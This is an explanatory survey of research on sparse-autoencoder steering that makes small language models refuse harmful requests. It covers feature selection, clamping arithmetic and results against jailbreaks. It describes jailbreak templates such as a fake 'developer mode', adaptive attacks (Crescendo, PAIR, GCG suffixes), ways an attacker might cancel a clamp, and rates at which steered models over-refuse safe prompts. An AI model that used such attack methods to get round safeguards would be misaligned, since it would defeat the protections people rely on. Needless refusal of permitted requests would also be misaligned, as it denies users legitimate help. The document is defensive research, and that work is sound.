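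Even with matched prompts, comparing harmful and safe prompts did not isolate refusal. As a baseline, Ding and colleagues took the 40 features that differed most between the two sets and clamped them to −1 in Qwen3.5-4B-Base. Harmful replies fell from 90.3% to 65.0%, but explicit refusals also fell, from 3.7% to 2.3%, and 19% of replies collapsed. They label this baseline with O'Brien and colleagues' paper, although that paper's method amplifies features and finds them from a refusal. A feature that is more active on harmful prompts may help the model recognize harm, so turning it down could weaken refusal. In chat models, erasing the refusal direction, which comes from the same kind of comparison, largely stopped refusals.

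He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used contrasting prompts only to choose the layer. They worked with the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B and followed Arditi and colleagues' procedure for finding a refusal direction. They considered only the first 80% of layers, because a direction near the end of the network might only suppress particular refusal words. The best direction came from layer 18 in the smaller model and layer 19 in the larger. They then chose the feature using one written example, a request for a hacking guide followed by a one-sentence refusal. They kept the features active on at least five tokens of that refusal and chose the most effective one, but the paper does not specify how they measured effectiveness at this step.

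As a control, He and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with a randomly chosen feature. Without steering, the model refused 68.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The random feature cut this to 2.3%, while the selected feature raised it to 95.0%, so pushing the model in an arbitrary direction does not produce refusals. However, they counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so part of the drop under the random feature may be garbled text counted as compliance. The selected feature also did not consistently make refusals more selective. On XSTest, it widened the gap between unsafe and safe refusal rates from 55 to 66 points in the smaller model but narrowed it from 65 to 43 in the larger one.

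Other groups chose the layer differently. O'Brien and colleagues trained autoencoders at six layers of Phi-3 Mini and used layer 6, which had by far the lowest training loss. Low loss may not be a good criterion, because when Assogba and colleagues compared 13 public autoencoders for Gemma 2 at a fixed layer, neither reconstruction quality nor the number of active features reliably predicted how well steering worked. For their own method, they tried the middle layer of each model and the layers on either side, and kept the one that best balanced safety and general ability on validation data.

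### The same request with and without a jailbreak

CC-Delta (Context-Conditioned Delta Steering) removes the difference in subject matter. Assogba and colleagues, at Apple and ETH Zurich, compared each harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak. The request's wording is identical in both, so a feature that merely detects a harmful topic should respond similarly each time and largely cancel out. The remaining difference reflects how the surrounding text changes the model's representation of the request.

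Assogba and colleagues collected 808 harmful requests from two similar datasets, StrongREJECT and AdvBench, and set half aside for testing. They put each of the other 404 into five jailbreak templates, including a role-play as an amoral adviser and a fake "developer mode", which gave 2,020 pairs of a request and its jailbreak version. The data consist only of prompts, so no one had to generate or label replies. The method can learn only from templates that contain the request word for word, but the features it selected also helped against jailbreaks that rewrite the request.

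For each pair i, they ran both prompts through the model and the autoencoder. They then averaged the feature activations over the request's tokens in each version and subtracted:

d⁽ⁱ⁾ = mean(z on the request alone) − mean(z on the same tokens inside the jailbreak)

Each feature f has a list of 2,020 differences, D_f, in which a positive entry means that the jailbreak weakened the feature. The selection has four steps.

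The first step removes features whose difference is non-zero in more than 95% of pairs, because they probably reflect the format of the templates. Leaving out this step made the results worse.

**2. Testing whether the change is consistent.** The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops zero differences, ranks the rest by absolute size, and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. Suppose six pairs gave differences of 0.9, 1.1, 0, 0.7, 1.4 and −0.2. Without the zero, the ranks are 3, 4, 2, 5 and 1, and those of the positive differences add up to 14 out of a possible 15. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, a total of at least 14 would occur in 2 of the 32 possible arrangements of signs, so p = 0.0625. The test does not assume that the differences are normally distributed, which would be a poor assumption for activations that are mostly zero. Assogba and colleagues tested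 for increases and decreases separately.

The third step corrects for the number of tests. With 65,536 features and a threshold of p < 0.05, up to about 3,300 could pass by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest rank that satisfies p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted features to about 5%. CC-Delta keeps features that pass in exactly one direction.

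**4. Rank the remaining features.** The score is the standardized median shift:

R_f = |median(D_f)| / (standard deviation(D_f) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The median limits the influence of a few extreme pairs, and the division makes features with different scales comparable. A feature that does not change in most pairs has a median of zero and gets the lowest possible score, so features that shift across most requests rank above those that matter only for a particular topic.

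Steering moves each of the top n features by a multiple of its average difference, which pushes it back towards its value on the plain request. The number n can be adjusted after selection.

Assogba and colleagues removed parts of the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see what each contributed:

| Version | Tokens compared | How features are chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CC-Delta | The request only | Tests, then median shift | Best balance of safety and general ability |
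| No token matching | The whole prompt | Tests, then median shift | Large losses on MMLU, and other abilities decline faster |
| No statistical filter | The request only | Size of the average difference | Substantially worse balance |
| Neither | The whole prompt | Size of the average difference | High safety, but MMLU scores and fluency collapse |

Both parts matter on this model. CC-Delta also had its largest advantage over dense steering there, so the effects may differ in size on the other three models.

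The selected features are hard to interpret. Of the 25 highest-ranked in Llama, the first concerns legal limits on free speech, which seems relevant. The descriptions of others mention web links, musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. All 25 were weaker in the jailbreak than in the plain request, and only six were active in the jailbreak. Assogba and colleagues take this as a sign that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates. That fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that an adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction.

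Some of these features may disappear inside a jailbreak because of the request's position in the prompt rather than its framing. A wrapper usually puts a lot of text before the request, so a feature that is active only near the start of a text would also disappear. Comparing identical tokens cannot distinguish the two causes, but wrapping harmless requests in neutral text of the same length would help.

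### Separate features for harm and refusal

REINS is based on the view that refusing a disguised request involves both weakening the harmful answer the model is about to give and making a refusal more likely, and that different features may control these two tasks. Ding and colleagues therefore select features for each task separately. They trained their own autoencoders at every layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base and Qwen3.5-4B-Base, using mostly general text with some safety data. Base models rarely refuse, so making them refuse is a different problem from strengthening a chat model's refusals.

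For the refusal features, they wrote four refusal instructions and four refusal answers and combined them into 16 pairs. They measured each feature's average activation on the answers, and compared it with two other averages, one from 16 neutral question-and-answer pairs and one from the harmful replies that the unsteered model gave to calibration prompts:

Δ_f = mean on refusals − max(mean on neutral answers, mean on harmful answers)

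Because the larger of the two comparison averages is subtracted, a feature scores high only if it is more active on refusals than on both neutral and harmful answers. A hypothetical feature for polite assistant phrasing, with averages of 3.0 on refusals, 2.9 on neutral answers and 0.1 on harmful ones, scores only 0.1. A feature with averages of 3.0, 0.5 and 1.2 scores 1.8. This helps filter out ordinary features of polite or grammatical writing, which are also active in a refusal and so can be picked up when candidates are taken from a single one.

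The harm features are different for every prompt. REINS first lets the model begin its unsteered answer and takes up to 32 tokens, ending at a sentence or line break where possible. It reduces this opening to the content words that also occur in the prompt, and then scores each feature by how much it supports those words:

attribution of f = Σ (activation of f × gradient of the words' log-probability with respect to that activation)

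The sum roughly estimates how much less likely the words would become if the feature were switched off. Because it measures a feature's effect on the output, it comes closer to finding output features than comparing activations does. The method sets the highest-scoring features to zero throughout the final answer and discards the unsteered opening.

In both selections, Ding and colleagues multiply the scores by hand-set weights that favour later layers and depend on the kind of text that activates each feature. For instance, they keep only 15% of the harm score of a feature that appears to concern refusal or safety, to avoid switching it off by mistake.

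When Ding and colleagues used only the harm features, the model gave fewer harmful answers, but it often replaced them with harmless replies that weren't refusals. The refusal features alone produced more refusals but left many harmful answers in place. Only the combination gave both few harmful answers and many refusals. The two sets of features barely overlapped, which supports the idea that they have different functions. Selecting harm features anew for each prompt requires generating an extra partial answer and calculating a gradient before the real reply begins.

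REINS uses written refusals rather than the model's own, which can be too rare to learn from. Ding and colleagues also tested CorrSteer, which looks for features whose activations correlate with successful refusals. The unsteered 4B model refused only 3.7% of their disguised requests, so CorrSteer had few successes to learn from. It reduced harmful replies to 43.7%, but 20.3% of the steered model's replies collapsed.

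### How many features are needed

The methods disagree widely on this:

| Method | Features steered at once |
|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, main experiments | 1 |
| He and colleagues | 1 |
| CC-Delta | Tens to hundreds for strong protection |
| REINS, 4B model | 12 turned off, 2 amplified |
| REINS, 2B model | 8 turned off, 8 amplified |

Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier feature steering gave disappointing results because researchers used only a handful of features and may have trusted automatic descriptions too much. The criticism about using few features fits the earlier point that one poorly aligned feature pushes the residual stream mostly in unrelated directions. The criticism about descriptions does not apply to O'Brien and colleagues, who chose features by testing their effects.

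Suppose that each decoder direction has a cosine similarity of c with the refusal direction, and that the remaining parts are perpendicular to one another. To move the residual stream a distance R towards refusal with one feature, a researcher must also move it sideways by

R × √(1 − c²) / c

If k features contribute equally to the movement towards refusal, their sideways movements partly cancel, and the total sideways movement is smaller by a factor of √k than with one feature. In Galichin and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-2B, the top feature had a similarity of c = 0.10, so it moves the residual stream about ten times as far sideways as towards refusal. With 64 such features the ratio falls to about 1.2, which corresponds to an overall similarity of 0.63. The real combination of 64 features reached 0.51, so this simplified calculation is roughly right. It also implies that a feature closely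 aligned with refusal would benefit little from adding others.

Steering with more features helps only if the total steering strength is divided among them. O'Brien and colleagues clamped features 22373 and 20528 to 12 at the same time, which increased the total strength. The model then refused 98.8% of WildGuard's unsafe prompts but also 90.3% of the safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that equal clamp values may not be the best way to combine features, and they later used the same pair at values of 4 to 6 against GCG attacks, with much smaller losses on benchmarks.

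Several features also seem able to produce refusal independently. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from their two features that natural refusals do not depend on a single feature. Joad and colleagues find a shared core of features with a long tail of specialized ones, which also suggests redundancy. This redundancy makes it easier to find a feature that triggers refusal, but harder to tell which features the model normally uses. If a researcher switches one off and the model still refuses, the others may have compensated.

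REINS is the main evidence against the need for many features. For the 4B model, Ding and colleagues considered up to eight refusal features and kept two, because the others did not improve the balance between refusals and collapse. Two may be enough partly because REINS amplifies its refusal features only for the first eight tokens of the reply. Models tend to continue as they have begun, so a brief push that produces the opening of a refusal may be sufficient. REINS also turns off 12 features, which account for much of its effect. Because the selection changes with each prompt, REINS uses far more than 14 features across a whole test set.

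## Amplifying the features: clamping, adding and multiplying

Once researchers have chosen a refusal feature, they can amplify it by setting its activation to a fixed value, adding a fixed amount to it, or multiplying it by a constant. The choice of method matters most on harmless prompts, where a refusal feature is usually inactive or nearly so.

### Clamping

O'Brien and colleagues steer by clamping, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does the same, following Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Let x be the residual-stream vector of one token at the steered layer. To clamp feature i to the value c:

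1. Encode x to get the activations z₁, z₂ and so on, one for each feature.
2. Decode them to get the reconstruction x̂, and store the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
3. Overwrite zᵢ with c and leave every other activation as it is.
4. Decode the edited activations to get x̂′.
5. Add the error back and pass x′ = x̂′ + e to the next layer.

Because the decoder's output is a weighted sum of decoder directions, changing one activation from zᵢ to c changes only one term:

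x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec

x̂′ = x̂ + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

x′ = x̂′ + e = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

The clamp moves the residual stream only along dᵢ, because the contributions of all the other features cancel out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their autoencoder, which has 24,576 features, with every decoder direction fixed at length 1, so c − zᵢ is also the distance moved.

In the toy dictionary from the background section, the refusal feature is number 3, with the direction (−0.6, −0.8). The table shows the effect of clamping it to c = 12 on two tokens, one where the feature is naturally inactive and one where its activation is 3.

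| Step | Natural activation 0 | Natural activation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector x | (3, 2) | (−2.1, −2.8) |
| Activations z | (2.5, 1.5, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
| After overwriting | (2.5, 1.5, 12) | (0, 0, 12) |
| Decoded vector x̂′ | (−4.7, −8.1) | (−7.2, −9.6) |
| Error e | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.3, −0.4) |
| Steered vector x′ | (−4.2, −7.6) | (−7.5, −10.0) |
| Total change | 12 × d₃ | 9 × d₃ |

Clamping pushes harder on tokens where the feature was inactive, so a harmless question that does not activate the refusal feature gets a bigger push towards refusal than a harmful request that already activates it. Where the natural activation is zero, clamping adds the constant vector c × dᵢ.

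If the natural activation is higher than c, clamping lowers it. With c = 12, a token with an activation of 15 would move by −3 × d₃, so the clamp would weaken refusal where the feature was strongest. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) avoids this problem by adding a fixed multiple of the decoder direction. Setting the activation to the larger of c and zᵢ would also work. The risk is greater at low clamp values, and O'Brien and colleagues tested values as low as 0.5 on Llama 3.1 8B.

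### Leaving out the error term

O'Brien and colleagues describe the error term as optional, though they include it in their main experiments. Without it, the next layer receives

x̂′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ − e

The extra −e removes everything that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In the toy example, the first token ends up at (−4.7, −8.1) instead of (−4.2, −7.6). This removal happens on every token, even if the clamp changes nothing, so a test without the error term mixes the effects of steering and imperfect reconstruction.

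On Phi-3 Mini the second effect seems to be small. O'Brien and colleagues ran the model with the autoencoder in place and no steering:

| Set-up | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| Autoencoder, no steering | 66.46% | 66.25% | 85.67% |

These figures presumably come from the reconstruction alone, because adding the error back would have reproduced the original model exactly. One score fell and two rose, so a difference of two or three points on these benchmarks may be noise. The much larger losses under steering come from the change along dᵢ.

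### Adding a fixed shift to many features

CC-Delta adds to activations instead of overwriting them. Assogba and colleagues multiply each selected feature's average difference between plain and jailbroken requests by a steering strength α, and add the result to its current activation:

z′ = z + α(m ⊙ Δ)

Δ is the list of average differences, and m contains 1 for each selected feature and 0 for every other feature. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so only the selected features change. Decoding z′ and adding the error back gives

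x′ = W_dec z + b_dec + α W_dec(m ⊙ Δ) + e = x + v, where v = α W_dec(m ⊙ Δ)

The first two terms are the ordinary reconstruction x̂, and adding e to it gives x. The decoder is affine, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so a fixed change in the activations produces the same change in the output whatever the activations were. The vector v therefore does not depend on the prompt, and researchers can compute it once and discard the autoencoder.

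Suppose that in the toy dictionary a jailbreak weakens the refusal feature by 2 on average and strengthens the weapons feature by 1. With α = 1.5, the shift is

v = 1.5 × [2 × (−0.6, −0.8) − 1 × (1, 0)] = (−3.3, −2.4)

Every steered token gets this same vector. Where the weapons feature is inactive, its edited activation is −1.5, which the encoder never produces. Setting negative values to zero would avoid that, but the change would then depend on the token, so the method would no longer reduce to adding one vector.

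Assogba and colleagues checked the algebra numerically on four models, comparing steering through the full autoencoder with the single addition on about 15,800 tokens per model. The steered vectors differed by roughly one part in ten million on average and by at most 15 parts in a million, which is about what rounding would produce.

At run time, CC-Delta has the same form as steering along the refusal direction, so any advantage must come from how the autoencoder helped to choose the vector. A clamp does not add the same vector at every token, because c − zᵢ varies from token to token.

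### Multiplying the natural activation

Clamping and adding both push towards refusal on every steered token. Multiplication by a factor f pushes only where the feature already has some activation:

x′ = x + (f − 1)zᵢdᵢ

Multiplying zᵢ changes nothing if zᵢ is zero. O'Brien and colleagues tried multiplication on Phi-3 Mini's feature 22373, partly to see whether amplifying an existing signal would damage general ability less than clamping. They multiplied the pre-activation, the encoder's value before the autoencoder discards all but the 32 largest values, so a tiny value that the autoencoder would normally discard can presumably survive.

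| Factor | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.5% | 21.6% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 32.8% | 67.73% | 82.41% |
| 250 | 88.5% | 55.6% | 43.70% | 43.70% |
| 500 | 91.5% | 74.0% | 1.80% | 31.08% |
| 1,000 | 93.0% | 73.2% | 0.26% | 18.80% |

The two identical scores at a factor of 250 may be a copying error, but the trend is clear without them. A factor of 100 left MMLU almost unchanged, and a factor of 500 reduced it to 1.80%. Random guessing on four-choice questions would score about 25%, so most replies at a factor of 500 probably contained no valid answer.

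This means the feature is active on ordinary exam questions, because multiplying zero would have done no harm. The activation must also be weak, since a hundredfold increase barely mattered. At a factor of 500, a natural activation of 0.024 produces the same push as clamping an inactive feature to 12. This matches Yeo and colleagues' reason for clamping refusal features instead of multiplying them.

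Multiplication didn't make steering more selective either. With a factor of 500, the model's refusal rate rose by 52 percentage points on the safe XSTest prompts and by only one point on the unsafe ones. The model already refused most of the unsafe prompts, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that alarming words in the safe ones may activate the feature. The result is still poor for a method meant to act only where the model already showed some sign of refusing. They conclude that the feature's own activation can't be used to decide when to steer without further work. This evidence comes from only one feature in one model.

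### Removing some features while adding others

In REINS, Ding and colleagues edit the harm features and the refusal features on different stretches of the reply:

| Feature | Reply tokens 1–8 | Later reply tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feature | Set to 0 | Set to 0 |
| Refusal feature | z + b | z |
| Any other feature | z | z |

The amount b is the feature's selection score multiplied by a scale, which is 5.5 for the 4B model. The hypothetical refusal feature that scored 1.8 in the previous section would get 9.9 added to its activation. If a feature is in both sets, REINS sets it to zero.

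Setting a feature to zero is the same as clamping it with c = 0. If the method keeps the error term, this changes the residual stream by −zⱼdⱼ, which removes the feature's contribution and does nothing where the feature was inactive. Clamping to a negative value is cruder because it changes the residual stream on every token, even if the feature was never active. At c = −1, the change is −(1 + zⱼ)dⱼ.

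This may partly explain why so many replies collapsed under Ding and colleagues' comparison method, which clamped its features to −1. With stronger clamps, they got even fewer harmful replies, mainly because more replies were empty.

The zeroing continues after the refusal push ends, which matters because the harmful answer could resume if its features became active again.

### Layers, tokens and running costs

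| Method | Layer | Tokens steered | Work at run time | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6 of 32, in Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B | Apparently all | Encode and decode each token | Feature, clamp value |
| Multiplication (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6 of 32, in Phi-3 Mini | Apparently all | Encode and decode each token | Feature, factor |
| CC-Delta | 14 of 26 (Gemma 2 2B), 20 of 42 (Gemma 2 9B), 17 of 32 (Llama 3.1 8B), 19 of 28 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | All except special tokens | Add one vector per token | Number of features, strength |
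| REINS, 4B model | Harm features from layer 14 upwards, of 32 | The reply only | Partial answer, gradient calculation, edits at several layers | Layer range, two feature counts, scale, length of the refusal push |

O'Brien and colleagues describe the clamped features as "consistently active", which suggests that the clamp applies to every token of the prompt and the reply. They also steer much earlier in the network than the other studies do. In REINS, for example, 36.5% of the harm features selected for the 4B model came from its last two layers. Ding and colleagues found that including early layers could suppress the output too much, while using only very late layers was too weak. They argue that early edits can damage the model's understanding of the prompt. That might help explain why O'Brien and colleagues' steering hurt unrelated abilities, but nobody has tested a clamp on the same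 feature set at different depths in Phi-3 Mini.

CC-Delta skips special tokens, such as the marker that begins a text, because they are unlike the text its autoencoders learned from. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also doesn't steer the first token. Skipping these tokens matters more for clamping than for adding a fixed vector, because the size of a clamp's shift depends on the encoder's estimate. If the encoder wrongly gave the first token an activation of 200, clamping the feature to 12 would shift the token's vector by −188 × dᵢ. But skipping all special tokens would also skip some of the formatting tokens at the end of a request, where the strongest refusal features activated in the Qwen case study.

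The difference in computing cost is large. Assogba and colleagues timed the steering step alone:

| Model | Full autoencoder, per token | Single vector addition, per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.916 ms | 0.071 ms | 12.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.039 ms | 0.073 ms | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.221 ms | 0.076 ms | 29.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.040 ms | 0.077 ms | 26.7 |

Running the full autoencoder adds about 1.1 seconds to a 500-token reply from Llama, while the vector addition adds about 0.04 seconds. The autoencoder also takes up memory, because with 131,072 features and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, its two matrices hold about 1.1 billion numbers, more than an eighth as many as Llama has.

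With a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, clamping one feature could take almost as little computation as adding a vector. zᵢ depends on only one row of the encoder, so the model would need just that row and the feature's decoder direction. The top-k autoencoder that O'Brien and colleagues used has to compute all 24,576 values to determine whether feature i is among the 32 largest.

REINS needs the most compute of these methods. Training its autoencoders took 350 million tokens for each of the 4B model's 32 layers. REINS took 7.79 seconds to answer each harmful prompt on one data-centre GPU. At that rate, 300 prompts take about 0.65 hours, but the whole run took 1.54 hours because it included building the feature sets. If building them includes choosing harm features separately for each prompt, answering a new prompt takes longer than 7.79 seconds.

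The settings also have to be tuned for each model. O'Brien and colleagues needed much lower clamp values on Llama than on Phi-3 Mini, and Ding and colleagues used a scale of 5.5 for their 4B model, 5.0 for the 2B model and 7.5 for Gemma-3-1B-IT.

Assogba and colleagues made the search more systematic. They limited how far any one measure of general ability could fall, then chose the number of features and the steering strength that gave the most safety within that limit. They found that safety and general ability mostly changed steadily as either setting increased, which makes the search easier to automate.

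## What amplification does against jailbreaks

Amplifying a refusal feature made small open models refuse many more harmful requests. It also lowered the success rate of all three automated attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran against Phi-3 Mini. The size of these gains depends heavily on the attack and on how researchers judge the replies. The models also refused more harmless prompts and scored lower on benchmarks, which the next section covers.

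### Harmful requests in a single message

The simplest test sends the model one harmful prompt and checks whether it refuses. O'Brien and colleagues did this with Phi-3 Mini on the unsafe prompts of WildGuard and XSTest, clamping feature 22373 to 10 or 12. They compared clamping with two other defences. One was a system prompt that told the model not to generate harmful content and to refuse users who keep rephrasing a request. The other, attention steering, made 64 of the model's 1,024 attention heads give more weight to that system prompt.

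| Defence on Phi-3 Mini | WildGuard: unsafe prompts refused | XSTest: unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33% | 90.50% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 96.50% |
| System prompt with attention steering | 91.60% | 98.50% |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 10 | 90.65% | 92.00% |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 12 | 96.02% | 94.00% |

He and colleagues count 754 unsafe prompts in the WildGuard test set. By that count, the number that Phi-3 Mini failed to refuse fell from about 314 to 70 at the lower clamp value and 30 at the higher one. There was little room for improvement on XSTest, where the unsteered model already refused 181 of the 200 unsafe prompts.

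O'Brien and colleagues do not report separate results for WildGuard's plain and disguised requests. Chat models usually refuse plain requests, so most of the gain probably came from disguised ones, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. On XSTest, they counted partial refusals as refusals, including replies that decline and then answer anyway.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct behaved similarly. With feature 28305 clamped at 2.5, it refused 79.97% of WildGuard's unsafe prompts, compared with 59.81% without steering, a difference of about 150 prompts. Raising the clamp to 4 added only 4.5 points. With the other feature tested, 22992, refusals reached 91.38% at a clamp of 6 but fell to 87.67% at 8, so stronger steering does not always produce more refusals. O'Brien and colleagues report only single-message tests for Llama, so the results below on multi-turn and automated attacks are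 for Phi-3 Mini only.

In June 2026, He and colleagues steered two Qwen3 chat models with one feature each. Their third test set, labelled "mixed" here, contains 572 harmful instructions from four public collections. The last column gives the increase as a share of the prompts that the unsteered model did not refuse.

| Model | Unsafe prompts | Refused, no steering | Refused, refusal feature added | Share of the gap closed |
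|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | XSTest | 59.5% | 76.0% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mixed | 41.7% | 66.7% | 43% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WildGuard | 26.3% | 40.1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest | 68.5% | 95.0% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | 76.0% | 93.0% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | 40.5% | 54.9% | 24% |

Steering closed the smallest share of the gap on the WildGuard test set, which has the most disguised prompts. He and colleagues suggest that the features they chose may not transfer equally well to every test set. O'Brien and colleagues closed 90% of the gap for Phi-3 Mini by clamping feature 22373 at 12. The two results are not directly comparable because He and colleagues counted stock refusal phrases, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier.

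The randomly chosen feature again nearly eliminated refusals. On the mixed set, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate fell from 76.0% to 1.2%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 41.7% to 0.3%.

Even the right feature works only within a narrow range of steering coefficients. As He and colleagues increased the coefficient, refusals of unsafe prompts rose, peaked at a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5, and then fell to near zero. They chose their settings from these curves, which use the same three test sets as the table, so the table's figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

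### Attackers that respond to the replies

Crescendo and PAIR are harder tests because the attacker adapts to the steered model's responses. O'Brien and colleagues ran both with the same five objectives: instructions for a Molotov cocktail, misinformation about vaccines, a text blaming the gender pay gap entirely on women's choices, a guide to malware, and a white supremacist manifesto. Phi-3 Mini refuses all five when asked directly.

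In Crescendo, GPT-4o played the attacker in 90 to 110 conversations per objective. An attack counted as successful if any turn in the conversation produced the harmful content. Each of the last two columns shows a system prompt defence with no steering, from a different set of results in the same paper.

| Objective | No defence | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 | System prompt (main results) | System prompt (appendix) |
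|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molotov cocktail | 87.63% | 76.15% | 45.45% | 96.60% | 100% |
| Vaccine misinformation | 21.88% | 17.76% | 17.17% | 7.10% | 25.8% |
| Pay gap | 23.66% | 27.52% | 17.35% | 28.60% | 59.4% |
| Malware | 79.78% | 41.35% | 40.40% | 7.82% | 100% |
| Manifesto | 66.67% | 50.94% | 42.55% | 6.67% | 71.0% |
| **Average** | **55.92%** | **42.74%** | **32.58%** | **29.36%** | **71.2%** |

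Steering lowered the average attack success rate, mostly by reducing success on the three objectives where the unsteered model was weakest. The small changes on vaccines and the pay gap could be due to chance, since each rate is based on about 100 conversations and has a margin of error of several percentage points. At the higher clamp, two in five attacks seeking a malware guide still succeeded.

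The two columns for the system prompt are hard to reconcile. Its refusal rates on WildGuard and XSTest are identical in both (69.5% and 96.5%), so the wording was presumably the same. Yet Crescendo's average success rate against it is 29.36% in one column and 71.2% in the other, and the malware rate goes from 7.82% to 100%. Many of these percentages match fractions of about 30 conversations (25.8% is 8 out of 31, for example), so the samples may be smaller than the paper describes, but small samples alone could not produce a gap that large.

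O'Brien and colleagues take the discrepancy as a sign that language models are difficult to use as judges. They also warn that absolute success rates will probably change as developers revise PyRIT, the software that ran the attacks.

The comparison between steering and a system prompt depends on which baseline is right. If the system prompt lowers the attack success rate to 29.36%, it protects slightly better than the strongest steering. If the true figure is 71.2%, the system prompt is worse than no defence, and steering protects far better. The result for attention steering also depends on the baseline. Its average attack success rate was 67.70%, which is more than double the first baseline but slightly below the second, which comes from the same set of runs.

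PAIR was more effective than Crescendo against the unsteered model, and low clamp values barely affected it. GPT-4o judged these attacks.

| Clamp on feature 22373 | Average PAIR success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.44% |
| 2 | 91.12% |
| 4 | 86.88% |
| 6 | 82.04% |
| 8 | 70.30% |
| 10 | 41.10% |
| 12 | 10.01% |

Three-quarters of the reduction in attack success came between clamp values of 8 and 12, the range in which Phi-3 Mini's benchmark scores also fell sharply. At 12, attack success rates ranged from 0.8% for the pay gap to 19.5% for vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues did not report how many of the failed attacks ended in a refusal and how many in a reply too poor to be harmful. Steering at this strength roughly halved the model's MMLU score, so some of the protection may come from lost ability.

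An average success rate also understates the threat from an attacker who keeps trying. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average over attempts from the share of harmful goals that at least one of N attempts achieves. If each PAIR run had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and about 88% in twenty. Attempts on the same goal are not independent, so the real figures could be lower, but a low average rate is weak protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts.

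CC-Delta also has PAIR results, which are easier to interpret alongside dense steering on the same models.

### Attackers that know about the steering

GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure" and a promise to do what the user asked. O'Brien and colleagues expected clamping to counter this by keeping the refusal features active.

They clamped features 20528 and 22373 together at low values and tried two sets of suffixes. The "direct" suffixes came from a search that used Phi-3 Mini's own gradients, and the "transfer" suffixes from a search on Llama 2 and Vicuna models.

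| Clamp on both features | Direct GCG success | Transfer GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.75% | 25.90% |
| 4 | 13.00% | 6.90% |
| 5 | 8.00% | 4.05% |
| 6 | 3.25% | 1.50% |

These are the best results in the paper, because the benchmark losses were small at these settings. A single feature clamped to 8 cut PAIR's success by less than a quarter, while this pair cut direct GCG's by 94%. Two features push harder than one at the same clamp value, but that does not account for the difference. If their directions were perpendicular, clamping both to 6 would move a token where both were inactive by √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5, only slightly farther than clamping one feature to 8.

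The main weakness of the GCG test is that the search for direct suffixes ran on Phi-3 Mini with steering switched off, so the suffixes were optimized against a different model from the one under attack. An adaptive test would run the search with the clamp in place, which is straightforward for anyone with the weights because the steered model still has gradients. PAIR and Crescendo did interact with the steered model, but they used only its replies.

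A clamp also doesn't guarantee how far the residual stream points along the feature's direction, because it fixes only the feature's activation. Activations in a ReLU autoencoder cannot be negative, so the activation is zero when the stream points away from refusal. The clamp then adds c × dᵢ to the existing negative component.

In the toy dictionary, the first token starts at (3, 2). Its component along the refusal direction (−0.6, −0.8) is

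3 × (−0.6) + 2 × (−0.8) = −3.4

Clamping to 12 brings that component only to 8.6. An attacker who could drive the component to −12 beforehand would cancel the clamp at that token. A suffix could also act on the layers after the clamp, through directions the clamp does not change. Whether GCG could find such a suffix for Phi-3 Mini is an open question.

The closest evidence on adaptive attacks comes from Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, though they did not amplify any features. They replaced the residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let GCG optimize through the autoencoder for 500 steps. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the median attack success rate was 55.0% on the original models and 19.05% on the models with an autoencoder.

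Their results also suggest that GCG suffixes are fragile. On Gemma 2 9B, suffixes from unmodified models succeeded only 0.9% of the time when the autoencoder kept 11 features active per token, and 21.2% when it kept 310. The less accurate reconstruction broke more suffixes, even though it did not target refusal.

O'Brien and colleagues add the reconstruction error back, so their autoencoder changes nothing by itself, but their clamp still displaces the activations that the GCG suffix was tuned to exploit. They did not run a GCG test with an unrelated feature clamped to the same value, which would show how much of the protection comes from refusal and how much from disrupting those activations.

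### Disguised requests and four possible outcomes

Ding and colleagues tested REINS on GUISE, their set of 900 disguised requests. The requests cover hate, crime, violence, pornography and self-harm, with 20 prompts for each of 45 scenarios. The disguise is fiction, such as a novel or a game, in 36.8% of them.

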